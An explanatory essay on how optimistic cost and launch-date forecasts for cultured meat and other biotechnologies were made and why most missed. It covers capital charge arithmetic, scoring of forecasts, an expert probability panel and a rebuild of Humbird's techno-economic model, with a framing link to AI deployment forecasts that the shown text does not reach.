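# Why optimistic cost forecasts for new biotechnologies missed, and what that says about AI deployment forecasts

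## What a cost forecast says and how it is made

A cost forecast for a new technology is an estimate of what its product will cost to make at a later date, usually made before anyone has produced it in quantity. Investors use these forecasts to decide what to fund, and governments use them to choose between research programmes. Backers of cultured meat, gene therapy and several industrial processes that use microbes or enzymes predicted low costs and early dates, and most of those forecasts missed. Companies and analysts now make similar forecasts about AI deployment, which covers what AI will cost to use, how fast its owners will build capacity and how widely people will use it, but not what it will be able to do.

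Cost forecasts for cultured meat are well documented. In August 2013 Mark Post, a physiologist at Maastricht University, served two tasters in London a hamburger that his laboratory had grown from cow cells. AP (2013) put the cost of the project at €250,000, which Google co-founder Sergey Brin had paid. Post had already calculated that the technology of the day could make the meat for $70 a kilogram, and he expected it in supermarkets in 10 to 20 years, according to Scientific American's *Test-Tube Burger*. Two years later he was setting up a company, Mosa Meat, whose founders hoped for general sale in 2020, The Independent reported. RetailDetail's *Dutch start-up creates hamburgers in a lab* (2016) reported hopes of an €11 burger within three years, and in Reuters' *Lab-grown meat to hit markets at $10 patties* (2019) a company spokeswoman projected a production cost of about €9. By November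 2026 The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) was describing a sector in retreat, partly because of high costs and trouble scaling up. Four months earlier, Bambridge-Sutton's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026) had reported that the consultancy Arthur D. Little saw cultured meat edging closer to the price of ordinary meat. To judge any of these figures, a reader has to know what it measured.

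*Scale‐up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021) describes a process in which a producer takes cells from a live animal and lets them multiply in a series of larger and larger tanks of growth medium, a liquid of sugar, amino acids, salts and proteins. The last tank yields tonnes of slurry for mince or nuggets. To deliver a gene with a virus, a manufacturer removes most of the virus's own genes, packs a working copy of a human gene into the shell, and makes enough of these particles to treat a patient. A doctor then gives the particles to the patient, whose cells use the gene.

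### Cost, price and the plant

Unit cost is what the maker spends to produce one unit, such as a kilogram of meat, a dose of a drug or a task completed by an AI system. Price is what the buyer pays. A maker without rivals can charge many times the unit cost, and one with spare capacity may sell below it. Packers, carriers and shops also add their own costs and profits. Humbird estimates that cells costing $25 a kilogram to produce in the factory would sell for at least $50 a kilogram in the supermarket.

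Journalists mixed up cost and price early on. Kedmey and Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Lab-grown burgers could get $330,000 cheaper*, wrote of "a staggering drop in the price of lab-grown beef", but nobody was selling it yet, and only the estimated cost of making it had fallen.

Unit cost has an operating part and a capital part. Operating cost covers sugar, power, wages and repairs, and recurs for as long as the plant runs. Capital cost is what the owner spends to get the plant running. *Equations and Variables in the ATB*, a reference page from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), counts everything spent up to the start of commercial operation. Engineers turn this cost into a capital charge, the share that sales must recover each year.

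Costs also depend on how many plants of the same kind came before. Engineers call the first one a pioneer plant. Its suppliers build to order, its builders find design faults on site, its lenders want more interest, and its operators may need years to reach full output. A mature plant, or "nth plant", comes after many like it, when builders have solved most of these problems. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), a study for the research institute RAND, linked large errors in cost estimates to how fully engineers had defined the design when they made the estimate, to later changes, and to how much of the technology was new. A first plant tends to do badly on all of these. *Techno-economic comparison of process technologies for biochemical ethanol production from corn stover* also projects that a pioneer plant will cost more than an nth plant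 both to build and to operate.

### The general formula

Nearly every forecast of unit cost comes down to one sum:

> unit cost = inputs per unit × input price + (plant cost × capital charge factor + yearly fixed costs) ÷ yearly output + labour and energy per unit

The first term is the cost of materials. If a kilogram of product takes two kilograms of sugar at 50 cents a kilogram, this term is $1. The bracket contains the costs the owner pays whether or not the plant runs, which are the capital charge, upkeep, insurance and permanent staff. Dividing their sum by yearly output gives the fixed cost per unit. The last term covers labour and energy costs that rise with each unit made.

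Power engineers use the same calculation for electricity. In the *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE) Calculator Documentation* from NLR (formerly NREL), fuel replaces the inputs, and yearly output is the 8,760 hours in a year times the fraction of them in which the plant generates. NLR describes the result as the minimum price at which the project breaks even, so it includes the return that lenders and shareholders require. It is still a cost in the sense used here, because buyers may be willing to pay more or less.

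The capital charge factor is

> i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

where i is the yearly interest rate and n the number of years in which the owner must recover the money. Humbird takes 7.5% and 10 years, common values for food factories. Then 1.075^−10 is 0.485, 1 minus 0.485 is 0.515, and 0.075 divided by 0.515 is about 0.146. For every $100 of construction cost the plant has to bring in about $14.60 a year for ten years. Repaying $100 in ten equal parts would take $10 a year; the other $4.60 is, on average, the interest on a shrinking debt.

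With n = 1 the factor is 1 + i, because the owner repays the whole sum plus a year's interest. As n grows very large, the factor falls towards i, because the owner then pays little besides interest. Between these limits, the choice of n and i matters a good deal. The factor drops to 9.8% over 20 years at 7.5% and rises to 19.9% over ten years at 15%. At 7.5%, an analyst can cut the capital charge by a third without changing the design, by assuming that the plant lasts 20 years instead of ten. NLR warns that the choice of rate can tilt a comparison towards one option or another.

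### One plant at full and at half output

Suppose a plant costs $100 million and can make 10 million kilograms a year. A 14.6% capital charge is $14.6 million a year, and upkeep, insurance and permanent staff cost another $5.4 million, so fixed costs total $20 million a year. Materials cost $1 a kilogram, and labour and energy together cost another $1.

At full output, the $20 million comes to $2 a kilogram, so the unit cost is $4. At half output, the $20 million is spread over 5 million kilograms, or $4 a kilogram, so the unit cost rises to $6 even though the recipe and the price of sugar haven't changed. The second row below repeats the calculation for a plant that turns out to cost twice as much to build.

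| Unit cost per kilogram | 10 million kg a year | 5 million kg a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plant costs $100 million | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Plant costs $200 million | $5.46 | $8.92 |

Running at half output adds $2.00 per kilogram, and the more expensive plant alone adds $1.46. Together they add $4.92, more than the $3.46 sum of the two, because a larger cost is spread over fewer kilograms. First plants often have both problems at once.

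Suppose the market price is $5. The $100 million plant earns $1 a kilogram at full output, loses $1 a kilogram at half, and breaks even at two thirds of capacity. Even at half output the owner will probably keep selling, because each kilogram brings in $5 and costs only $2 in materials, labour and energy, while the $20 million must be paid whether or not the plant runs. This is one ordinary way a price can stay below unit cost for years, so neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

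The operating hours assumed in a cost forecast are often hard to find. Risner, Li and colleagues (2020) state theirs in *Preliminary Techno-Economic Assessment of Animal Cell-Based Meat*. They assume that the plant runs at capacity all year, with no time lost to filling or cleaning the tanks, and they ask readers to treat the result as a minimum.

### A conditional result

A techno-economic analysis is a model that computes the cost of a product from the inputs, equipment and output of a plant that usually does not yet exist. Analysts of emerging technologies often work with future scenarios (Ashizawa, Rubio and colleagues, 2022, *Entomoculture*). The analyst draws the process step by step, works out how much material goes in and how much product comes out, sizes and prices the equipment, adds buildings and engineering fees, and calculates the product's cost from the totals.

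Humbird, Davis and colleagues (2011), in *Process Design and Economics for Biochemical Conversion of Lignocellulosic Biomass to Ethanol*, did this at NREL for a plant that turns corn stover, the stalks and leaves left after the harvest, into fuel. Their arithmetic fits the formula closely:

- A dry ton of stover costs $58.50 and yields 79 gallons of ethanol, so stover costs 74 cents a gallon.
- Acid, ammonia, glucose for making enzymes, and other materials add 41 cents.
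- The plant costs $422.5 million, of which the installed equipment accounts for only $232 million. At a capital charge factor of 0.131 that is about $55 million a year, or 91 cents on each of 61 million gallons.
- Fixed costs add 17.5 cents and waste disposal 2.5, while the sale of surplus electricity takes off 11.

The total is $2.15 a gallon, and more than two fifths of it pays for the plant. The forecast explicitly assumes that the process meets a set of performance targets for 2012 and that the plant costs what an nth plant would cost. Its figures also imply that the plant runs 350 days a year, because making 61 million gallons at 79 gallons a ton takes 772,000 tons of stover, and the plant processes 2,205 tons a day. If the plant ran half as many days, the capital and fixed costs per gallon would double, and the total would be about $3.24.

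The result therefore has the form "if these inputs hold, the cost is X". Humbird and colleagues present their model as a way to see how much each performance target would lower the cost, and to help the Department of Energy compare research proposals. Neither use requires believing that such a plant will exist by 2012. But someone who quotes the $2.15 as the expected cost of ethanol, without the conditions, makes the error of *scenario read as prediction*. This is the first error to look for in any forecast, because readers can't tell from the number alone that it depends on conditions.

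### Writing a forecast down so that it can be checked

Cost forecasts can lose their conditions when people repeat them, as happened with cultured beef. CB Insights, a market research firm, wrote that the cost of a lab-grown patty had fallen from $325,000 to $11 in two years. The online magazine Inverse traced the $11 figure to an interview in which Post told an Australian news station that it may be possible to produce a kilogram for $80, or a little over $11 for a five-ounce patty. If those were Australian dollars, the patty came to about $8.50 in US money. Nobody had made a patty at that cost, and the figure excluded delivery, cooking and serving.

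To check a forecast later, a reader needs seven items, and it helps to write them down the day the forecast appears. The table lists what a reader could have noted for the $11 patty and the NREL gallon.

| Item | The $11 patty | The $2.15 gallon |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: cost or price, and what it covers | Cost of growing the meat only | Minimum selling price, including a 10% return after tax |
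| Unit, with currency and its year | Five-ounce patty; probably Australian dollars | US gallon of ethanol, in 2007 dollars |
| Product | Cultured beef; the 2013 patty had no fat | Ethanol from corn stover |
| Scale | None given | 61 million gallons a year |
| Date | None given | Performance targets for 2012 |
| Conditions | "May be possible" | 76% of the theoretical yield; nth-plant costs |
| Author | Post, who set up a company to sell the meat | NREL and an engineering firm, for a department that promotes ethanol |

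The unit of a cost figure causes a lot of confusion. AP gives €250,000 as the cost of the whole 2013 project. *2013*, an article in Maastricht's university paper, Observant, puts the cost at about €250,000 for each of three patties. If AP is right and there were three, each cost about €83,000. AP converted the €250,000 into $330,000, but Reuters converted it into $280,400 in 2019 because the exchange rate had moved. Percentages omit the unit altogether. Murray, in *How the €250,000 lab-grown burger cut costs*, reports a fall of more than 99.99%, which would still allow a cost of nearly €25 a burger, or over €170 a kilogram for a patty of the original size.

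The product can change unnoticed, just as the unit can. Humbird and colleagues give two figures for their ethanol, $2.15 a gallon and $3.27 for the amount that replaces a gallon of gasoline, because ethanol holds less energy. A driver should compare the second figure with the pump price of gasoline. Comparing figures for different units, or for a different and easier product, is the error of *changed unit or product*.

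Conditions need the most care, because a loosely worded one can make a forecast impossible to contradict. Mosa Meat projected a €9 burger "once production is scaled up". If production never scales up, the projection has not strictly failed, and the company can repeat it every year. A forecast avoids this problem if it also predicts that the condition will be met by a given date. A checkable version of Post's $80 forecast might have read (the wording and most of the numbers are invented): by the end of 2020, a plant making at least 1,000 tonnes a year will produce minced beef cells, without fat and without calf serum in the growth medium, for at most 80 Australian dollars a kilogram in 2015 money, including the capital charge. Under that wording, the forecast would have missed if nobody had built such a plant by the end of 2020.

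## Count how earlier forecasts turned out

Mosa Meat missed its dates, but one company's record can't show whether a whole field tends to be too optimistic. To find out, someone has to collect many dated predictions, decide in advance what counts as success, and exclude predictions whose dates haven't arrived. They can then count how many of the rest came true and record whether each miss was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

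In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), Neil Dullaghan, who works at an institute that advises charitable funders, counted how earlier forecasts for cultured meat turned out. He started with 186 public predictions compiled by journalists at *Mother Jones*, most from cultured meat companies and a few from researchers. He added 11 collected by Animal Charity Evaluators and 76 he found himself, for a total of 273.

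By then 84 of the forecasts had come due, of which nine were right and 75 were wrong. Every wrong forecast of when cultured meat would go on sale was too early. A sale in Singapore on 19 December 2020 decided most cases. The California company Eat Just sold chicken nuggets made of about 70% cultured meat in a restaurant there, charging about $17 for two small dishes and losing money on them.

Dullaghan's total for wrong predictions doesn't match its parts. He lists 56 about products going on sale, three about matching the price of ordinary meat, and 20 about mass production or other kinds of meat, which makes 79. He had corrected the first figure from 52 and seems not to have updated the total. Using 79 lowers the share of correct predictions only from 11% to 10%.

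In January 2022 Dullaghan updated the count, this time only for predictions that cultured meat would be on the market. Ten of 90 were right. The earlier count for such predictions was nine of 65, so one of the 25 added predictions was right.

### Which of the nine were really right

Vague wording makes a forecast hard to score, and it probably made this group look more accurate than it was. Post said in 2017 that he was at least three years from selling a burger. Unnamed scientists said in 2010 that the public would have to wait at least another five to ten years. The Israeli company Aleph Farms said in December 2018 that its steak would not be on sale for at least two years. Dullaghan read these forecasts literally and scored them all as right. But a forecast of a minimum wait is wrong only if the product arrives sooner, so these would still count as right if the products never arrived.

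Two more hits are doubtful for other reasons. Post said in 2014 that a "commercially viable" product was achievable within seven years, but the nugget that counted as fulfilling this prediction sold at a loss. Eat Just was credited with predicting its launch date, but it made the prediction in the week of the launch. Without these five, four correct predictions remain out of 84, or about 5%. One of the four came from Bruce Friedrich, head of the Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. He said in March 2018 that products would be available at a high price within two to three years, and he was right about the date and the price.

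Aleph Farms also shows how much the wording matters. In the same month, it said its steak was "at least two years" away and that it expected the steak to be ready to sell *within* two years. The first statement counts as a hit and the second as a miss, though a reader of either would have expected steak around the end of 2020.

### Eight promises and what became of them

Most of the collection is about dates. The list below also includes forecasts of cost and volume, some from outside the collection.

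- In February 2018 Josh Tetrick, head of Just (later Eat Just), said the company would put cultured meat on sale by the end of that year. A year later it promised a nugget in Asia during 2019. The first sale came in December 2020.
- In March 2018 Memphis Meats, now UPSIDE Foods, was aiming for expensive restaurants by 2019 and for production costs of $3 to $4 a pound by 2021, the level of meat in a grocery store. US regulators cleared its chicken in 2023, according to Fox (2026), in *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production*. In November 2026 the company announced sales at eight Californian restaurants, at what it calls prices comparable to premium organic chicken. That is a price and not a cost, and the product also contains soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil.
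- Aleph Farms plans to put the steak it promised for 2020 into Singapore restaurants in 2027, now that it has approval there, as Chakraborty (2026), in *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*, reports.
- In February 2017 Post predicted that most companies would have small-scale, fairly expensive products on the market by 2020 or 2021, and that prices would suit the broader public between 2023 and 2025. By early 2026 regulators had cleared seven companies out of more than 140, according to GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026).
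- Tetrick, looking at drawings of a giant factory, said that his company would build the first one by 2025 and be the world's largest meat company by 2030. Joe Fassler tells the sequel in The New York Times' *The Revolution That Died on Its Way to Dinner* (2024). In 2022 the company announced a US plant with ten tanks of 250,000 litres each. Projected costs then spiralled, funding dried up, and a construction partner sued for about $100 million. The largest cultured meat plant that GFI could name in early 2026 had 35,000 litres in total.
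- In 2021 Blake Byrne, then at GFI, expected the industry to make hundreds of tonnes "within kind of this year next year". An essay on a forecasting website, Metaculus' *How Much Cultured Meat Will There be by 2050?*, puts the true figure for 2021 in the hundreds of kilograms. Until 2023 Singapore was the only country where anyone could legally sell the product. GFI later said that it had made no official forecast.
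- Reports by three consultancies, Kearney, McKinsey and BCG, implied between 1,000 and 90,000 tonnes a year by 2025, by the same essay's calculation. UPSIDE's claimed capacity in November 2026 is about 450 tonnes, less than half of the lowest figure, and Fox notes that nobody has verified the output.
- Mosa Meat hoped in 2016 for an €11 burger within three years. In December 2025 it announced that it had cut costs by a factor of 100,000 since 2013. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, works this out at about €8 a pound, which would be €2.50 for a burger of the original size. If the company's figure is right, it has beaten its old target on cost, though years late. It still can't sell the burger in the European Union, which has not approved cultured meat.

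Counting forecasts only as right or wrong leaves out how late they were, which is often more useful to know. Tetrick first promised that Just would take ten months, and it took 34. Aleph Farms gave itself two years and will have taken at least eight. Mosa Meat's founders said in 2015 that they would need five years, and eleven have passed. Companies that closed, such as Meatable in December 2025, have no delay to measure, so an average over the survivors would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

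### What distorts the count

The count includes repeated predictions by the same company. Just missed two dates for starting sales and then announced the date correctly at the last minute. These count as three predictions, though all were about the same event. A company that issues a new date every year can add many misses that share one cause, so the 84 resolved predictions amount to far fewer than 84 independent tests. Counting only each company's first dated promise would be fairer.

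Scoring predictions before they are all due causes a subtler problem, because only the most optimistic ones can be judged. Suppose that in 2018 ten people each name a different year for some event, from 2019 to 2028, and it happens in 2024. As a group they did well, since their median guess was between 2023 and 2024. But someone who scores them at the end of 2021 can judge only the three who named 2019, 2020 and 2021, and will find that all three guessed too early.

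This must have affected a count made in 2021, when 113 predictions of market entry were still open, but it can't be the whole explanation. The nugget's sale in Singapore would have shown any prediction of a later first sale to be too pessimistic, and Dullaghan found no such prediction. He also found no correct prediction made more than seven years ahead. Only 18 of the 113 open predictions were made more than five years ahead, so most have come due by now, and the later record of UPSIDE, Aleph Farms and Eat Just gives little reason to expect that many more of them came true.

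Most of these predictions reached the collection through the press, so journalists add their own bias. People who think a technology will take 30 years, or who have no idea, seldom make headlines. In 2021 The Daily Beast's *Lab-grown Meat is Coming (Soon) To a Table Near You* included the caution "if industry reports are to be believed" in its text but not in its headline. Such coverage continued in November 2026, when VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week* compared the $330,000 burger of 2013 with a menu price of $12. The first figure was the cost of a beef research project, and the second was the price of a restaurant dish made with blended chicken. The bias isn't absolute, though, since The Counter, a US food magazine, republished the Mother Jones map of launch predictions under a heading about repeatedly missed deadlines.

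### Scenarios that became predictions

Some of the best-known numbers were never predictions, so counting them as misses would be unfair to the people who calculated them. McKinsey's *The real thing*, a summary of an article from June 2021, gives $25 billion as the yearly sales that cultured meat "could" reach by 2030 if consumers accept it and the price suits them. That would take about two million tonnes at the $12 to $13 a kilogram that the consultancy's market estimates implied. If an investor or journalist drops those conditions and writes that the market *will* reach $25 billion, it is fair to count the miss against them.

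Companies sometimes drop the condition themselves. In 2026 Aleph Farms told the trade publication AgFunderNews about a techno-economic analysis of its process. AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* reports that the analysis projects a unit cost of $6.45 a pound and a 47% gross margin at the price of conventional beef. It quotes the company's chief technology officer as saying that the analysis "validated that profitability is achievable". Such an analysis can't validate its own assumptions, and Aleph Farms had not yet sold a steak.

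A reader can check for this error by asking whether the person who made the calculation also said how likely the conditions were. If they didn't, the calculation is not yet a prediction that can be scored.

### The sceptics by the same rule

Sceptics have a better record on dates, partly because their task was easier. On 20 May 2021 Fassler wrote in a headline on The Counter's *alternative protein* page that cultured meat was unlikely to be on store shelves that year. He was right, and the first sale in a US shop came in 2025. But anyone who had said "not this year" every year from 2010 would have been right ten times before the Singapore nugget, without any knowledge of the technology. Such forecasts deserve credit mainly when others confidently predict the opposite, as several companies did in 2021.

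Many sceptical forecasts can't be scored. Joel Stone, an industrial biotechnology consultant, told Fassler the odds were zero that cultured meat would reach 10% of the US supply within Fassler's lifetime. That will take decades to check. GFI wrote in 2021 that a room of stem cell biologists in 2015 would have laughed at the idea of consumers eating a government-approved product by 2021. If so, they were too pessimistic. But GFI names none of them, and nobody wrote down the dates they expected, so the record includes the companies' errors but not theirs.

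Some cost forecasts also seem to have been too pessimistic. In a 2020 GFI survey of growth medium suppliers, 37% expected even their cheapest medium to cost more than $5 a litre to produce in five years. In 2025 several companies announced costs of $0.20 a litre or less. Those are the companies' own figures, and cheap medium alone would not make the meat cheap. But if the figures are roughly right, more than a third of the suppliers were far too pessimistic.

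### A panel with probabilities

A forecast of "within two years" can only be right or wrong, but one with a probability attached also shows how sure the forecaster was. Dullaghan and his colleague Linch Zhang collected forecasts with probabilities in late 2021 and published them in 2022 in Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*. They hired one cultured meat scientist and five highly ranked forecasters from Metaculus, where people post probabilities for future events. Each had 15 hours to spend over about three weeks, and none could see the others' answers.

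The main questions were whether producers would sell more than a given tonnage in any 12 months before the end of 2031, 2036 or 2051. A product counted only if its meat came mostly from cultured cells, and every answer was conditional on no transformative AI arriving first. Zhang and Dullaghan combined the answers as follows.

| Tonnes sold in 12 months | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
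| More than 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| More than 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 10 million | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| More than 50 million | not asked | not asked | 9% |

The world produces about 545 million tonnes of meat and seafood a year. The panel gave a 3% chance of reaching one million tonnes of cultivated meat by 2031, while McKinsey's scenario requires about two million in 2030. The panel gave a 6% chance of selling more than 100,000 tonnes by 2031 at under $10 a kilogram wholesale.

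None of these forecasts is due before the end of 2031. The low figure for that year looks likely to hold so far, since 100,000 tonnes would take more than 220 plants of UPSIDE's claimed capacity. The figures for 2051 are much less certain, and they depend on how the two researchers combined the answers. They turned each probability into odds and took the geometric mean. If one person says 40% and another says 4%, the odds are 2/3 and 1/24, their geometric mean is 1/6, and the combined probability is about 14%. A plain average would give 22%.

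### What the reviewers found

In September 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the panel's forecasts. In *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, forecasting specialist Manheim (2025) scored the work 85 out of 100 and thought its method basically sound. He objected that the panel was small and that its members never discussed or revised their answers, although doing so tends to improve forecasts. He considered geometric pooling reasonable, but noted that it gave lower figures than a plain average in almost every case. He also objected that the summary hid strong disagreement among the forecasters, two of whom had put the chance of 50 million tonnes by 2051 above 40%, compared with the reported 9%.

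He also found that a table given to the forecasters mixed up grams and kilograms, which made one study's cost for a growth factor, a protein that makes cells divide, 1,000 times too high. The authors replied that this looked like a typo, that it was "plausible it influenced things a little", and that they were unsure it was critical to the results. They could not tell which forecasters had read the table. Their reply seems fair but limited. Rethink Priorities had already admitted a different error, in the wording of a question on amino acids, and had withheld the combined answer.

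The more serious criticism is that the report treated techno-economic scenarios as predictions. Manheim pointed out that the highest costs in the studies came from scenarios built on the input prices of the day. Those scenarios showed what meat would cost if nothing got cheaper, which nobody had forecast. This is the same mistake as before, but in the pessimistic direction. It probably mattered, because most of the panel had no background in the field. One member wrote of being generally pessimistic because of the challenges described in Humbird's study, while the most optimistic member did not mention Humbird's estimates. Still, Manheim expects the panel to be right about 2031, and objects mainly to the 46% for 2051, which he thinks is far too low.

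In *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, Seinkmane (2025), a biologist in the field, rated the work 70 and argued that it was already out of date. The panel had put the chance of more than 250 cultured meat researchers by 2036 at 52%, and she believes the field had passed that number by 2025. Zhang had said that credible evidence of costs below $100 a kilogram would change his mind. Seinkmane cited company claims of under $20, while noting that the companies have an interest in making them. Such claims need to be treated with caution. Future Meat, which later became Believer Meats, claimed $17 a kilogram in 2021, or perhaps $30 with buildings and labour included, and it shut down in December 2025.

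Specialists still disagree widely about cost. For a workshop in May 2026, eight participants estimated what a kilogram would cost in 2036, and The Unjournal's *Beliefs Elicitation Responses* (2026) lists answers from $1 to $100. One participant was 80% sure of a range of $4 to $12, and another gave $80 to $200. At least one of these ranges will be wrong, and because both participants gave a date and a unit, readers will be able to check them in 2036.

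### Why the dates slipped

The forecast dates were missed too often, and too consistently in one direction, for chance to explain, even after generous allowance for repeated claims and early scoring. The cause is harder to establish because several explanations fit the same pattern. Friedrich blames slow regulators and scarce capital, and says the science has done better than its critics assumed. Fassler, after almost 60 interviews, concluded that the leading companies built expensive plants before they had solved basic technical problems. The pandemic may have delayed products due in 2020 or 2021, but not the nugget that Just had promised for 2019. Some forecasters were also trying to raise money, which may have encouraged them to promise early dates.

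Dullaghan didn't score any other technology by the same rule, so his count can't show whether cultured meat companies were more optimistic than other inventors are about their own work. He also had very little evidence on cost. Of 28 predictions that cultured meat would match the price of ordinary meat, only three had come due by 2021. All three were wrong, and most of the others named a year between 2024 and 2031.

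## Rebuild the cost model: cultured meat

Hopes for cheap cultured meat rest on a few techno-economic analyses, and most of the debate is about four of them. Risner and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, published the first of the four in December 2020. Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard (2021), of the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, modelled a 2030 factory in *TEA of cultivated meat*. Humbird, an engineering consultant, published his analysis in June 2021. Pasitka, Wissotsky and colleagues (2024) added measurements on chicken cells in *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken*. The results range from $1.95 to $437,000 a kilogram, partly because the teams asked different questions.

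The models use two ways of running a tank. In fed-batch production, operators add food while the cells multiply and then empty the tank. In perfusion, they keep replacing the liquid while a filter holds the cells back.

| Model | Question | Who was behind it | Process | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risner and colleagues | How far must the technology improve before beef cells cost as little as beef? | A food institute at UC Davis | 20,000-litre food-grade tanks, enough of them to replace 1% of US beef | $1.95 to $437,000 |
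| Vergeer and colleagues | What would bring the cost close to that of ordinary meat by 2030? | GFI, with data from more than 16 companies | 10,000-litre tanks, then small perfusion tanks where the cells mature; 10,000 tonnes a year | $6.43 to $22,421 |
| Humbird | Could cultured meat displace a measurable share of ordinary meat? | Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker | Fed-batch in 20,000-litre tanks, or perfusion in 2,000-litre tanks; about 6,800 tonnes a year | $37 or $51; about $22 with a cheaper feed |
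| Pasitka and colleagues | Can continuous production make chicken cells cheaply? | Hebrew University and Believer Meats, which the senior author founded | Perfusion in a 50,000-litre plant | About $13.70 |

Secondary tables often change such figures, so it is worth checking the originals. For example, The Unjournal's *TEA Comparison*, a largely AI-generated page, gives Humbird's yearly capital charge as about 20%, but his paper gives 15%.

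### Litres per kilogram, dollars per litre

The growth medium accounts for almost all of the difference between Risner's highest and lowest figures. Its cost per kilogram of meat is the number of litres needed multiplied by the price per litre.

In the first scenario, with 2019 prices and cell behaviour, the plants use 140 billion litres of medium a year to make 121 million kilograms of meat, or 1,157 litres a kilogram. At $376.80 a litre, the medium accounts for about $436,000 of the $437,000 cost per kilogram. In the last scenario, a kilogram takes 7.1 litres at $0.24 a litre, or $1.70 of the $1.95 total. The remaining 25 cents covers tanks, power, labour and finance, and is so small because the model includes only the main tanks. These cost $37 million for 121,000 tonnes a year, while Humbird's estimate is $328 million for a plant that makes about an eighteenth as much.

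To reach $1.95, cells must double every 8 hours instead of every 24, mature in one day instead of ten, and use a tenth of the sugar. They must also grow without FGF-2, the growth factor that adds most to the cost. Each millilitre must hold 200 million cells, which, at the cell size the team assumes, would fill the whole tank and leave no room for the liquid that feeds them. Dullaghan and Zhang report in *Cultured meat* that the team knew this was biologically implausible and wanted to allow for future inventions. Risner and colleagues call the scenario a bookend, in which nearly every technical problem has been solved, so it describes the limit of what is possible and isn't useful as an estimate.

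### Humbird's plant, item by item

Humbird's fed-batch plant has 24 production tanks of 20 cubic metres each and makes 6,800 tonnes of wet cells a year. Equipment and buildings cost $178 million, including $34 million for the production tanks, $23 million for the smaller tanks that supply them with cells, and $44 million for clean rooms, where filtered air keeps microbes out. He adds 60% for engineering and construction, then 15% of the new total for fees and contingencies, which brings the investment to $328 million. The paper's text gives the cost of equipment and buildings as $94 million, but only the $178 million in its table leads to the $328 million total.

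The cost of a kilogram has four parts:

- Amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and sugar cost $19. Sugar is only about 24 cents of that.
- Growth factors cost $3.
- The plant costs $12.
- Filters, power and labour cost $3.

Humbird's $12 a kilogram covers maintenance and insurance as well as the capital charge, although his text presents it as the capital charge alone. A capital charge of 14.6% on $328 million is $48 million a year, or only $7 a kilogram over 6.8 million kilograms. Maintenance adds 4% of the investment each year, and insurance adds 5%. Together, the three charges are 23.6% of the investment, or $77 million a year, which is about $11.40 a kilogram. Humbird's figure is higher because it is the sum of three rounded items. An analyst who copied only his capital charge would leave out more than a third of the annual cost of owning the plant.

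For amino acids he had no price to look up, since nobody sold them in the right purity at the right scale. He fitted a curve to the existing market, where products made in larger volumes cost less:

> price in dollars per kilogram = 4,467 × (tonnes produced per year)^−0.563

An amino acid made at 1,000 tonnes a year should then cost about $91 a kilogram, and one made at 10,000 tonnes about $25, a 73% drop for each tenfold rise in volume. The $19 figure therefore depends on demand from a whole industry making 100,000 tonnes of cells a year. If this one plant were the only customer, its amino acids would cost roughly $86 per kilogram of cells on the same curve.

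The curve may also be too high. In December 2025 GFI compared it with suppliers' quotes and concluded that Humbird had overestimated amino acid prices by a factor of two to ten, according to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026). Halving those prices would lower his $37 estimate to about $28, and dividing them by ten would lower it to about $20.

Humbird himself tried a cheaper feed, soy hydrolysate, which is soy protein that enzymes have cut into amino acids. At $2 per kilogram of amino acids, it lowers the cost by almost $16, to about $22. That is below $25, the most he thinks cells can cost if people are to buy the meat occasionally. Cells from the perfusion plant would still cost about $35.

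He calls the suitability and price of such a feed somewhat speculative, and later evidence supports him. *Highly Sustainable Plant and Yeast Hydrolysate-Based Alternative for Basal Medium* reports market prices of €1.80 to €28 a kilogram for plant hydrolysates, and one supplier's estimate of €40 a kilogram for scaled-up production. A kilogram of wet cells contains about 0.2 kilograms of protein, so at €40 the soy hydrolysate alone would cost at least €8 per kilogram of cells. Elliot Swartz, a scientist at GFI who is generally optimistic about costs, told The Unjournal that hydrolysates were unlikely to replace purified amino acids completely.

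### How many cells a tank can hold

Cheaper feed does not reduce the $12 plant cost, which depends on how many cells each tank yields. Humbird argues that biology and physics limit that yield.

Ammonia is the first limit on growth in most cultures. Cells release it as they break down the amino acid glutamine, and growth slows at about 5 millimoles per litre. In Humbird's simulation, ordinary cells reach that level at a density of only 7 grams per litre. He therefore assumes cells with a much less wasteful metabolism, which reach 110 grams per litre but would take a lot of engineering. Dullaghan and Zhang note that a longer version of his study, from 2020, put the cost with unmodified cells above $200 a kilogram. So even the best-known sceptical estimate includes a large favourable assumption.

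In tanks above 20 cubic metres, carbon dioxide limits how densely cells can grow. Operators remove it by blowing gas through the liquid, but too many bubbles can kill animal cells, which have no rigid wall. A more efficient metabolism won't help much, because cells would still give off about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they take up. Density therefore falls as tanks grow. In Humbird's model, costs are lowest with 50-cubic-metre tanks, because in larger ones the loss of density outweighs the savings on steel.

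Perfusion removes the ammonia, and oxygen supply then limits cell density. Even with gas that is 90% oxygen and the most vigorous stirring the cells can tolerate, they run short of oxygen when their density reaches 195 grams per litre.

The last limit on cell density is viscosity. Once cells fill about a quarter of the volume, they collide so often that the liquid thickens sharply. For Humbird's cells this happens at 258 grams of cells per litre, and using smaller cells would not raise that limit.

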